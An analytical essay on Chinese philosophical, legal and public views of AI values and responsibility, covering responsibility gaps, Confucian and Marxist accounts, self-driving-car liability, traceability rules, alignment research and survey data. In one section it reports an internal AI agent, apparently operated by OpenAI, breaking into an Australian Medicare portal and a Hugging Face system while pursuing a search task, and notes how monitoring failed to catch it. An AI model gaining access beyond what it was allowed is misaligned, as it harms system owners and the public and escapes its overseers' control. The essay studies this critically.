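Suppose two hospitals instruct an AI assistant to tell patients the truth about a cancer diagnosis before it tells their families. The first hospital believes patients have a right to decide about their own lives, while the second is following a rule set by the local authorities. A survey of the two assistants this year would find no difference between them. If the authorities change the rule next year, the second hospital will change its assistant's instructions and the first will object.

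Zhao thinks hostile values come from the desires of selfish creatures, so he fears that AI will copy those values. Xia thinks values grow out of a body's needs, so a machine must have needs before it can have values of its own. A Marxist like Yuan would say that values grow out of practice, in which AI takes no part. Gabriel does not need to settle where values come from, because he is asking which principles people could fairly accept.

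Gan and Peng think that natural justice evolved with human genes and culture, which might explain why people find it appealing. But the origin of a value doesn't establish that AI should follow it, because undesirable traits such as jealousy probably evolved too.

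## Responsibility when AI causes harm

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant tells a healthy man that he has cancer, and he asks who is responsible. He could mean three things. *Causal responsibility* belongs to whatever caused the harm, which might be a person, a program or a storm. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or praise. Philosophers usually think it requires some control over what happened and some chance of knowing what would follow. *Legal responsibility* means having to pay compensation or accept punishment, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong.

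Blame for a harm and the duty to compensate for it can fall on different people. When an ashtray thrown from a Chinese tower block causes harm and investigators cannot identify who threw it, Article 1254 of the Civil Code makes the residents who might have done it share the compensation, except for those who can prove they did not.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. Their makers and operators can't fully predict or control them, so it seems unfair to blame these people, and blaming the machine makes no sense. The gap is mainly moral, since a legislature can close the legal one by making whoever keeps a dangerous thing pay for the damage it does. Even the moral gap is often smaller than it seems, because people can deserve blame for harm they couldn't predict in detail, such as a fire started by a toddler they left alone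 with matches.

### Responsibility as a property of a thing

*Reification*, a Marxist term made famous by the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács in 1923, means treating a relation between people as if it were a thing. *Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* warns that treating AI as a moral subject would reify responsibility and so hide the real structure of power. Responsibility is a relation because somebody answers to somebody else for something. If people say that the AI is responsible, responsibility starts to look like a property of the machine, and the people who built it, paid for it and gave it its task are overlooked.

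An insurer can hide behind its software by telling a customer that "the algorithm rejected your claim." She can't argue with an algorithm, and she never learns which manager decided how many claims it should reject. A government office can hide behind its software in the same way. The argument would hold even if AI were conscious, since companies already hide behind their employees, who are conscious.

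Western scholars of accountability have made much the same point. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it, among the barriers to accountability in computing. The Conversation's *The rise of the ‘machine defendant’* argues that the corporations that profit most from AI should answer for its costs. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for human operators who take the blame for a system they hardly control. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, and did not charge the company. Blaming a worker, like blaming a machine, can therefore hide who holds power.

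The two traditions agree that an inquiry should look for whoever had the power to prevent the harm. They differ over remedies. Nissenbaum and Elish want better rules and design, while a Marxist would also ask why competition pushes companies to release systems early. But power and profit are not the same as fault. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares in an AI company, for example, profits from the company but has no say in its decisions. Saying that an AI agent broke into a computer is also harmless if it only describes what happened, just as saying that a dog bit a child does not excuse the owner.

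### The tiger and its keepers

Early Confucian texts assign responsibility by role. In the *Analects* (16.1), two of Confucius's pupils serve a powerful family that is about to attack a small state. One of them protests that their master wants the war and they do not. Confucius answers that officials who can't do their job should resign. He then asks whose fault it is when a tiger escapes from its cage. The keepers are at fault, not the tiger, because guarding it was their job, even though they did not harm anyone themselves.

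Mencius anticipated the argument about reification. He told King Hui of Liang that a ruler who lets his people starve and blames the harvest is like a man who stabs someone and blames the weapon.

In Confucian thought, people in higher positions bear more responsibility. An ancient king in the *Analects* (20.1) asks that the people's faults fall on him alone, and later historians held that Confucius judged the worthiest men most strictly in the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, a chronicle they attributed to him. On this view, the head of an AI company is responsible for what its systems do even if he has never seen the code.

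Assigning responsibility by role is a good way to deal with the responsibility gap, because people can be held responsible for a system they agreed to oversee even if they didn't foresee the harm it caused. It works less well when the roles are unclear, as they often are in a large laboratory. Confucius wanted titles to match what people really do, so he would presumably object to a "head of safety" who has no power to delay a launch.

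It is also unclear who the people at the top answer to. Mencius once asked King Xuan of Qi what to do about a chief judge who can't control his officers, and the king said he would dismiss the judge. When Mencius then asked what to do about a badly governed kingdom, the embarrassed king changed the subject, and Mencius had no court that could hold him to account.

### Could AI answer for itself?

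Some Chinese authors, such as Sun and Wang, would give AI its own place in the chain of responsibility so that institutions could sanction it.

The legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia (2026) is more cautious in *中國人工智能立法*. The Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng*, joins *zhi*, which Sun uses for judgement and understanding, to *neng*, the capability to act quickly and well. Legal responsibility depends more on judgement. The law doesn't hold a ten-year-old responsible as it would an adult, even if the child is quick and strong. Today's AI has much more capability than judgement, so in most cases the developer, deployer or user should still be responsible. If the law ever gives highly autonomous AI a limited personhood, Sun thinks the purpose should be to allocate liability and risk, not to recognise the AI as a subject.

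Companies are legal persons in roughly this sense, but a company can pay damages because it owns property. An AI "person" could pay only if someone gave it money. If the sum were small, the maker would have escaped liability at little cost, as we would expect from the Marxist argument.

Punishing AI is even harder. Wang Shao (2026), in *The Alignment of AI Ethics Governance and AI Rule of Law*, points out that punishment works through the pain of losing property or freedom, which a self-driving car doesn't feel. A criminal record would also be useless, because every other car with the same software would behave the same way. If engineers have reset the system from the cloud, the system on trial is no longer the one that caused the harm.

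### The drunk driving problem

Wang Shao teaches in the school of Marxism at Tongji University in Shanghai, though none of the 33 works he cites is by Marx. He proposes a thought experiment in which a man drinks heavily at dinner and a friend walks him to his self-driving car. The man presses a few buttons and falls asleep in the driver's seat, and the car sets off for his home. Police stop the car and find that he is over the limit for drunk driving. Wang asks how they should punish him.

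Wang Shao varies the case of a drunk man in an automated car. In different versions, the man sleeps on the back seat, a friend starts the car, that friend is sober, or the car crashes. Wang Shao considers only highly or fully automated cars, because less automated cars need a human driver throughout. Chinese law punishes people who drive while drunk, but it doesn't settle who is driving in these cases. If the driver is whoever sits behind the wheel, the man can escape conviction by moving to the back. If it is whoever starts the system, the driver may be a sober friend who has since gone home. If a driver has to do both, the car may have no driver.

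If the car can't tell that the man is drunk, it has done no more than an ordinary car would. If its breath sensor detects that he is drunk and it drives off anyway, it looks like an accomplice. But if it refuses all drunk passengers, his wife can't use it to fetch him, and a rule that accepts any sober driver would let a thief take it.

Philosophers more often discuss self-driving cars through the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Wang Shao prefers his own problem because drivers hardly ever face the trolley problem, while police in some places have begun to encounter cases like his. He also thinks the trolley problem is a choice between lives in which the law has little role, whereas his problem involves a conflict between law and ethics.

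He criticises one popular answer to the trolley problem, an "ethical knob" with which passengers choose how far the car should favour their own lives over those of pedestrians. He objects that passengers need at least 27 seconds on average to resume driving. This objection fails because they could set the knob before leaving. His better objection is that the knob lets manufacturers pass their responsibility to their customers.

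Wang Shao assumes that the car does wrong by carrying a drunk man alone. But taxi drivers take drunk people home every night, and a car that never needs its passenger's help could do the same. The man may have made a sensible choice, in which case the law is out of date. The crash is harder to judge, because a driver who ignores a warning about a faulty sensor is normally to blame for what follows, but this man was asleep.

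### Tolerance, supervision and proportion

Wang Shao's solution starts from Iason Gabriel's "minimalism", the idea that people will not agree on the best values for AI but can agree on some outcomes to avoid. Wang then divides the work into three stages.

He wants tolerance for error at the design stage. A manufacturer would be negligent only if it failed in its duty of care, above all the duty to avoid preventable harm. If a car met national safety standards and still crashed, the manufacturer, seller and mapmaker would not be negligent. In return, manufacturers would have to build traffic law into the software, submit to regular ethical audits and recall faulty cars. The car should refuse to start for a drunk driver and alert an emergency contact instead. If the system oversteps its limits outside an emergency, the manufacturer bears responsibility for now.

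Once the cars are on sale, Wang Shao would treat the law as a red line and ethics as a more flexible standard. If a system broke the law and drunk driving resulted, all systems of that type would be taken off the market until a new version passed tests that combined law and ethics. Sellers would tell buyers which ethical principles the software follows. Wang also uses ethics to decide who counts as the driver. If a journey fell below a minimum ethical standard of safety, the authorities could treat the people involved as drivers and prosecute them, even where current law identifies no driver.

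When something has gone wrong, the penalty should be proportionate, meaning the mildest one that works. The sleeping man might do community service if nobody was hurt, or face only moral criticism if he knew nothing about the journey. A designer who knew that a manufacturer was exploiting a flaw would share responsibility but receive a lighter penalty, to avoid discouraging innovation.

Counting people as drivers on ethical grounds is the most worrying part of the scheme. Under Article 3 of China's Criminal Law, courts may convict people only of acts that the law expressly defines as crimes, and an ethical standard does not define a crime. The tolerance for error also leaves a gap, because a pedestrian run over by a fully compliant car may find that nobody was negligent. Chinese law lets her claim from the maker of a defective product, but not every crash involves a defect. Compulsory insurance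 could pay her whether or not anybody was at fault.

### What the logs must show

China's ethics review rules require developers to keep records that can be used to identify the person responsible for a problem. The draft of August 2025, which Zhu Yue quotes, tells them to log information about data, algorithms, models and systems, so that reviewers can trace the whole chain and locate the stage at which the problem arose.

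Ten government departments issued a final trial version of the ethics rules in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities*, reviewers must still consider the traceability of responsibility, along with human well-being and privacy. Institutions may use an outside review centre, but the same centre may not both review and re-examine a project.

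The 2021 ethical norms state that human beings are ultimately responsible, so the chain of responsibility has to end with a person, not a model. But a log mostly helps reviewers establish what caused the harm. It can record that an engineer changed a setting on Tuesday, but not that her manager had given her one day to do a week's testing. Unless reviewers ask about that too, they could use traceability simply to blame the nearest person, as in Elish's crumple zone.

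### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI research team asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to search the internet for information on public medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

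OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Applied to this case, the positions lead to roughly these answers:

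| Position | Who answers | For what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Perhaps nobody for the break-in itself | An act that nobody intended or predicted | Nobody, unless the law changes |
| Marxist | OpenAI and the people who direct it | Sending out an agent without the usual safeguards | The public |
| Confucian | OpenAI's leaders first, then its researchers; also the officials in charge of the portal | Failing in their roles as keepers | Those who depend on them |
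| AI in the chain | The agent as well as OpenAI | Breaking in to complete its task | An institution able to sanction both |
| Wang Shao | OpenAI, which for now bears the agent's responsibility | Not building legal limits into the agent | Regulators |
| Traceability rules | Whoever the records identify | A failure at one stage of the work | The institution's reviewers and the authorities |

The Australian government's choice of words in November is a good example of reification. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a release from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office about "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated government websites". Calling the agent "rogue" implies that it escaped its owner's control, which partly excuses the owner. But people can evidently use such language and still know who owns the machine. The wording does not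 seem to have misled the government, since by then Albanese had already complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his ministers were planning penalties for companies.

The responsibility gap exists in criminal law. Hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain access, and OpenAI calls the incident unintentional (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. A government review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that causes harm and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to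 argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Confucius used the same reasoning when he asked about the tiger.

There is no such gap in responsibility for the late warning, because people, not the agent, waited four weeks after documenting the breach and then sent the warning to an inbox meant for the public. By then, OpenAI could hardly have thought the incident was a one-off. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* records that OpenAI had reported on 21 July that an agent had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of the first notice inadequate.

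The review also found that the government's own procedures were not designed for such incidents. A Confucian would expect this self-examination, since Services Australia was responsible for the portal. This doesn't reduce OpenAI's share of the responsibility, because the two had different duties.

Wang Shao's principle of proportion might lead to a light penalty, since Albanese himself called the direct effects minor. But they were minor partly because this portal held statistics rather than patient files. If the penalty depends only on the damage, a company gets a lighter penalty for the same risk when it is lucky, so it makes more sense to base the penalty on the risk.

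The case also shows the limits of traceability. OpenAI's records showed what the agent had done, but nobody noticed for almost two months. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a security researcher who warns that, without dedicated monitoring, companies can't assume they will see what their agents do. According to Zhu Yue, the Chinese draft asks for continuous monitoring of running systems as well as logs, and in this case the monitoring would have mattered more than the logs.

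OpenAI could retrain or withdraw the agent. This might protect the next portal, but it is closer to repairing a machine than to holding someone responsible.

### Do duties come before rights?

Writers often say that Chinese ethics puts duties before rights. The modern Chinese word for rights, *quanli*, dates only from 1864, when it appeared in a translation of an American textbook on international law. In 1947 the philosopher Luo Zhongshu told a UNESCO inquiry that Chinese ethics emphasised fulfilling one's duty to one's neighbour over claiming rights. Liang Shuming, a defender of Confucianism, drew a similar contrast with the West in 1949. In the 1990s some Asian leaders used the idea to defend "Asian values" against Western criticism of their human rights records.

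Putting duties first fits the classical texts fairly well, since Confucius and Mencius say much about what people owe one another and have no word for a right in the modern sense. But they make their hardest demands of rulers and officials, so "duties first" needn't mean that ordinary people should obey and ask for nothing, although governments have used it that way.

The Marxist tradition pairs rights with duties. Marx wrote in the 1864 rules of the First International that there are no rights without duties and no duties without rights, though he told Engels that he had been obliged to include such phrases. China's constitution likewise gives citizens rights and requires them to perform duties.

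Current Chinese texts on AI support the claim only in part. The ethics review rules mostly impose duties, but these fall on companies and research institutions. A company's duty to keep records can protect a patient's right to find out why a machine misdiagnosed him. The European Union's AI Act also consists largely of duties for companies. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives individuals the right to demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them and to refuse decisions made by a machine alone. Wang Shao also wants sellers to respect the public's right to know and thinks any limit on citizens' rights must be proportionate.

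The claim is more accurate about enforcement. Under the ethics review rules, an institution answers mainly to its own reviewers and to government departments. People harmed by its system have to rely on other laws. Australia plans a similar arrangement, in which an AI company will have to report a breach to the government and the regulator will decide whether to penalise it.

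## How far philosophy influences Chinese AI research and regulation

Chinese officials and philosophers often say similar things about AI. Premier Li Qiang, for example, warned against making people subordinate to technology, which is also a concern in philosophy papers on alienation. But Chinese students all take compulsory courses in Marxism, so both groups could have learned the idea there rather than from each other. Philosophers who apply for state grants also have a reason to borrow official phrases, so some of the similarity may come from officials influencing philosophers.

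Dates can sometimes rule out influence. The Beijing AI principles recommended "optimizing symbiosis" in 2019, six years before Xia published his proposal for value symbiosis, so the phrase cannot have come from that proposal. Better evidence of influence than similar wording would be a philosopher's seat on a drafting committee, a citation in a technical paper, or a clause that changed after a philosopher objected to it. The first two are easier to find, because Chinese ministries rarely publish the arguments behind their drafts.

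### Committees, lectures and forums

Yan Hongxiu, a philosopher of technology at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is vice-chair of the Chinese ethics society's committee on technology and an adviser on AI governance to the Pujiang National Laboratory, better known as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to the slides for Yan's lecture *Alignment and AI Safety*. The laboratory trains large language models, so Yan has a formal way to reach people who build them. The posts alone do not show what Yan advised or whether anyone acted on it.

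A generative-AI research group hosts the lecture slides on its website. Yan, a philosopher addressing engineers, gives four aims of alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Yan then borrows an idea from the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi. A shoe stands between a person and hot sand, and a screwdriver stands between a person and a screw, but some newer technologies stand only between other technologies, with no person in the loop. Yan asks the audience who is aligning whom, and warns against assuming that more technology will solve every problem that technology causes.

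The slides mention neither Marx nor Confucius. Yan quotes Norbert Wiener on the fear that people will become parts of a machine. Wiener wrote that anyone an organisation uses as a cog or a lever is in effect an element of a machine, even if made of flesh and blood. Marx said much the same about factory workers. Students can therefore pick up the worry about alienation from this lecture without encountering Marx's theory or his question about who owns the machine.

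Forums bring philosophers together with lawyers and companies. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* reports on a 2021 forum in Hangzhou that the institute's centre at Peking University held with the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Zhu Jing of Xiamen University set out what Mencius, Xunzi, Hobbes and Hume thought about human nature, and argued that AI governance needs a fuller understanding of it. Cao Jianfeng of Tencent's research institute discussed the ethics committees at Google and Microsoft, and "model cards", short documents that describe a model for its users.

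The legal scholar Xu Ke did the most to connect theory with law. In a talk two months before China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law, Xu cited Marx's remark in *The German Ideology* that people are what they do to express their lives, and argued that algorithms control people by affecting that expression. Xu then described protections in the law, such as limits on profiling and a way to opt out of personalised recommendations. But the European Union had adopted many similar protections in 2016 without appealing to Marx. Xu's talk gives good reason to think a Marxist can justify the law, but it is only weak evidence of where the law came from.

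Some researchers bring philosophy into their own work, as Zhu Songchun does with his slogan about a heart for machines. Zeng Yi, who builds brain-inspired AI, was the lead drafter of the Beijing principles and sat on the committee that wrote the national principles of 2019. In a 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues call for AI with self-awareness and empathy that could live with people in a "symbiotic society".

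Another paper from Zeng's group bases its experiment on the story of Sima Guang, an eleventh-century boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. A simulated agent must decide whether to leave its own task to rescue someone, while doing as little other damage as possible. The story is Chinese, but avoiding side effects is a standard problem in Western alignment research.

Zeng is the clearest case of a link between philosophical ideas and policy, because he writes about ethics, runs experiments and drafts principles. But he is a computer scientist, as are many of the other experts with access to officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the people behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad, may be influencing the country's leaders, and cites a speech by Xi Jinping as a sign of this. It describes these people as worried about catastrophic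 risks and eager for common international standards. Western safety researchers share these concerns.

### The vocabulary of Chinese alignment research

Yan's four aims come from a survey of alignment research that Ji Jiaming of Peking University and colleagues first posted in 2023. The survey divides the field into "forward" alignment, which means training systems to be aligned, and "backward" alignment, which means checking and governing the result. Forward alignment includes learning from feedback and handling conditions that differ from those in training. An American researcher would recognise nearly all of these terms.

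The experiments use the same language. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly. Ji and others at Peking University use a method called Safe RLHF, in which people judge separately how helpful and how harmful each answer is. One model learns a reward *R* from the helpfulness judgements, and another learns a cost *C* from the harmfulness judgements. The assistant then learns to maximise the average of *R* while keeping the average of *C* below a limit *d*.

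A philosopher could point out that the choice of *d* and the judges' idea of harm involve hard questions about values, which the method leaves implicit. If the judges think it harmful to tell a woman that she does not have to marry, the assistant will learn to avoid saying so. The method makes the trade-off between help and harm easier to see and adjust, but it does not determine who should make it.

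Ji and colleagues later found that aligned language models tend to revert towards what they learned in their original training when they are trained further. They compare this to a spring, which pulls back harder the further it is stretched (Hooke's law). Sun and Wang could cite this finding as evidence that alignment is shallow. But Ji and colleagues took their metaphor from physics and did not need a theory of the subject to find the effect.

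Chinese developers write about safety in similar terms. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model describes a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve "helpfulness and harmlessness", terms that Anthropic's researchers had made familiar. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Yan advises, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. The framework sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The accompanying tests cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and persuasion. The persuasion tests come closest to reverse value alignment, but they measure whether a model can change people's minds and don't address Sun and Wang's worry about whether people can still form their own views.

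These researchers publish in English for an international audience, so they have as much reason to write about reward and robustness as a grant applicant in Beijing has to write about Xi Jinping Thought. Their vocabulary shows that they can do the work without the philosophers' concepts, though they may have read the philosophers.

Specialists from other fields have had a more direct effect on some datasets. For its 2023 project "100 bottles of poison for AI", Alibaba asked experts in subjects such as law, psychology and environmental sociology to write trick questions that might draw a bad answer from a model. Yan's slides discuss the project and include a question about whether driving a car with a big engine gives the owner "face", or social prestige. A philosopher would probably influence a model more by writing a hundred such questions about dependence on machines than by writing another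 paper on subjectivity.

Management research at least cites the philosophers. *企业人工智能价值对齐* (Wang Yanfei, Zhang Xiaonian and Zhu Yu, 2026) reviews research on how companies align their AI. It briefly mentions Xia's value symbiosis, but takes its five main criteria from an international survey of AI ethics: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. It notes that most such frameworks rest on Western values, and suggests that future research might draw on Confucian virtues such as humaneness and trustworthiness.

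In the same review, Wang Yanfei and colleagues also recommend that "people align with AI", meaning that companies should train their staff to understand AI, judge its output and work with it well. Sun and Wang use almost the same words to describe people surrendering to a machine's values, so counting search results for the phrase would be a poor way to measure Sun and Wang's influence.

### What people in China say about AI

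Philosophers have also tried to find out which values the public cares about. Zhang, Zhou and Zheng (2025), in *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, used 1,052 valid responses to a 2023 online questionnaire. Respondents rated nine AI-related values on a scale up to five. The study measured each person's general "value sensitivity" by asking how widespread, important and lasting such issues were. It then estimated how strongly each value's rating predicted this sensitivity.

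Transparency was the strongest predictor, followed by fair algorithms, job protection and clear responsibility. Human subjectivity came fifth and emotional balance sixth. "Value choice", which Zhang and colleagues define almost exactly as others define value alignment, came seventh. Information security and the environment had no significant effect. Teenagers under 18 and people over 55 were more sensitive than people aged 18 to 55, and people with postgraduate degrees were the most sensitive. Working in AI made no clear difference.

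These results do not show what people care about most. If almost everybody worries about data leaks, that worry will predict very little because it cannot distinguish sensitive people from others. The nine values had similar average ratings, between 3.48 and 3.79. Zhang and colleagues recruited some participants by convenience and some through other participants, so the sample may not represent the country.

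The result for subjectivity is even weaker evidence of the philosophers' concerns. Zhang and colleagues defined it as ensuring that AI respects human needs, values and rights, which is closer to human-centredness. They explain its rank by saying that AI threatens to alienate people and turn them into objects, but this is their interpretation. A rating out of five cannot show whether someone fears losing their own judgement.

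International polls with simpler questions show large differences between Chinese and American respondents. According to IT之家's *斯坦福调查显示* (2026), 84 per cent of Chinese respondents in Stanford University's AI Index are excited about AI products and services, against 38 per cent of Americans. In an Edelman survey, 72 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, against 32 per cent of Americans. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries, in which 69 per cent of people in China and 35 per cent in the United States said AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

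But someone can be hopeful about AI overall and still fear some of its possible effects. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024) asked about 1,000 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities. A second posting of the survey reports that only 7.5 per cent thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. Yet existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity or its future, ranked third among their worries, after surveillance and misinformation. About 61 per cent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

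Chinese scientists do not all share the philosophers' doubts about very capable machines either. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast was 28 years among those who had been undergraduates in China and 76 years among those who had been undergraduates in the United States. The survey is old and was about timing rather than danger. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw growing evidence that Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western concerns about extreme risks.

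### Rival explanations of Chinese optimism

Song attributes the relative lack of panic about AI in China partly to the country's traditions, which do not place humans above everything else. Someone who grew up with stories of Daoist immortals has already imagined beings more capable than people, and may see AI as another. Song adds that the *Book of Changes* teaches people to expect constant change and look for a way through it. Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists also stress self-cultivation, so many Chinese philosophers respond to talk of existential risk by asking what is wrong with human beings.

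Song offers this as a likely reason, but admits that a human-centred outlook is still common in rapidly industrialising China. That seriously weakens the explanation, because a tradition cannot calm people who no longer share its view of their place in the world. Song also says that many Chinese philosophers do not believe machines will surpass human intelligence, which could explain their calm without reference to the *Book of Changes*.

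Comparisons with other countries do not support the cultural explanation. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, as did 76 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 71 per cent in India, two countries where Confucianism and Daoism have had little influence. In Japan, which has a long Confucian and Buddhist history, only 42 per cent agreed. Ipsos warns that its samples in China and some other countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, which probably exaggerates the differences.

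Economic development fits this pattern better. Jacob Dreyer's *After The AI Revolution* (2026) describes a Chinese state that wants AI to bring basic prosperity to the countryside. Villages lack doctors and teachers, so an AI system could diagnose patients while local people nurse them, or tutor children whose grandparents never finished school. For a villager, the alternative to the AI is no doctor at all, rather than the doctor someone in Boston could see. But Dreyer describes the government's aims and does not show that villagers already get this care.

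Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, points to different economic outlooks and job prospects. Youth unemployment in China is close to 17 per cent, so this cannot mean that young Chinese people find work easily. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) suggests that the optimism comes from everyday benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. A state news agency has an interest in crediting the law, but people who went from cash to mobile payments in a few years may well expect the next technology to help them too.

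Nicholas Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, looks to political history. Foreign powers defeated and humiliated China in the nineteenth century, and reformers concluded that the country needed modern science and industry to survive. Bequelin quotes the reformer Kang Youwei, who insisted that Europe's strength and China's weakness had "nothing to do with philosophy". Kang was not dismissing philosophy in general, since he was a Confucian scholar who wanted to make Confucianism the state religion. Later leaders used technology to develop the economy and to monitor society for unrest. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* also links the memory of humiliation to today's American restrictions on Chinese technology companies.

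According to Bequelin, the Party claims to lead everything, so people expect it to control AI and hold it responsible for the results. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by cutting the power, shutting down the internet and arresting the people responsible. Confidence in the state could explain why people trust AI more, but it is not evidence that the state could stop a dangerous system. A national blackout would not shut down copies of a model running in other countries.

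Bequelin explains the government's enthusiasm better than the public's, but the two are hard to separate because the government influences what people hear. The SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025) asks how far the Chinese state would share a gloomy view of existential risks with its citizens. If it keeps bad news from them, a poll of their opinions partly reflects what they have been told.

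In *China's Last Bus*, Zilan Qian (2026) doubts that the polls show optimism at all. State companies laid off more than 24 million workers by the end of 1999, while people in the south-east were getting rich. Many people concluded that change was unstoppable and that anyone who missed it would be left behind. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this a "last bus" mentality. Qian sees it in the stadium crowds who once shouted English phrases together, and in the more than 250,000 people who paid for basic AI courses in 2023.

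Suppose an accountant in Shenyang, whose father lost his job at a machine-tool factory in 1998, signs up for one of those courses. If a pollster asks whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks and she says yes, she may mean that it saves her an hour a day, or that she is afraid to be the last person in her office to learn it. Qian argues that researchers cannot distinguish these answers in most surveys. Qian's own explanation, that people are afraid, also needs testing, since the same survey questions cannot confirm it.

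Development and recent experience therefore explain the public's attitudes better than ancient philosophy does, and political history helps explain why the government promotes AI. Tradition is more likely to explain the views of philosophers who spent years studying it.

### The objection of cultural essentialism

Cultural essentialism is the mistake of treating a culture as one fixed thing that makes all its members think alike. *Whose AI Will Rule The World?* (Dreyer, 2026) is a clear example, tracing Chinese optimism about AI to the writing on oracle bones about 3,500 years ago. The character for writing and culture originally meant "interlocking patterns", and Dreyer argues that a civilisation used to seeing individuals as parts of a larger network takes naturally to neural networks. The argument relies on a coincidence between two metaphors. People in China have used related characters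 both when they welcomed foreign technology and when they resisted it.

Bequelin's account is mostly political, but even he relies too much on language. He notes that the Chinese word for "artificial" joins the characters for "person" and "work", and thinks this makes AI sound continuous with other human products. The English word has a similar origin, in the Latin for craftsmanship, yet many Americans are still uneasy about AI.

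Song is more careful and writes mainly about philosophers trained in particular traditions. The objection becomes stronger when Song generalizes from them to "the East" as a whole. Song also reports that the Confucians are the most alarmed about care robots. If Confucianism can make people more worried about a robot nurse and less worried about superintelligence, anyone explaining this has to identify which Confucian idea is responsible in each case.

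Defenders of cultural explanations can answer the objection by showing how an idea reaches people. For example, Chinese schools teach every pupil that the country suffered because it fell behind in technology. That lesson is part of Chinese culture, and researchers can read the textbooks and compare people who studied different ones. They can do this without assuming that Chinese thinking never changes or that every pupil agreed with their teachers.

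Individual Chinese people may also disagree with Chinese philosophers. The New York Times quotes the film director Jia Zhangke, who wrote that what really matters is how people use technology. Sun and Wang would reject this view because it treats technology as neutral.

Song's explanation would be easier to judge if researchers compared people within China. If it is right, those who take Daoist or Buddhist ideas seriously should be less alarmed about AI than neighbours of similar age, income and education who do not.
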